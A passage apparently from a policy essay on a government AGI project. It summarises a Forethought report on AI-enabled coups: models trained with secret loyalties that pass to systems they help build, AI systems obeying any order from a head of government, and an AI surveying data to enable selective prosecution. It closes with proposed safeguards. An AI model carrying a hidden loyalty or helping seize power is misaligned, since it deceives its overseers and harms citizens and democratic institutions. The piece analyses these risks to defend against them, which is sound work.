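All of these arrangements assume that elections will keep working while the project runs. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar for the research group Forethought, argues that advanced AI could let a small group seize power, even in an established democracy. Leaders who want to break the law have needed soldiers and officials to help them, and some of those people refuse. AI systems that did the same work might obey any order from the head of the government. Someone inside a project could also train a secret loyalty into its models, which might pass it on to the systems they help build. A few officials could also keep the strongest tools for planning, hacking and weapons design to themselves.

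A government could hold on to power without staging a coup. O'Keefe imagines an AI system that combines lawfully collected data from many agencies, spots crimes that nobody had noticed and recommends cases for prosecution. The system would probably find thousands of crimes, and a government could use it to investigate its opponents while ignoring its allies. Each prosecution might be for a genuine offense. Elections would still take place, but some potential candidates would be facing prosecution.

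A government AGI project would not automatically let a president escape the control of elections. States and counties run American elections, and a president could not replace their staff with federal AI systems. Courts could order officials to stop interfering, and many would obey. Leaving AGI to private companies would not remove the danger, because they could also train secret loyalties into their models. But a single government project would put the most capable systems under a president who already commands the army and the prosecutors, and who may be running for re-election.

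The weeks after an election would be especially risky. A president who lost in November would still control the project until January 20. She would have more capable models than she had during the campaign and no further election to fear. Davidson and his co-authors recommend checking models for hidden loyalties, building them to refuse to help with a coup, and giving several independent bodies access to powerful systems. Congress would have to require these safeguards before the project produced such systems, when a president who ignored the law would still need many people's help.
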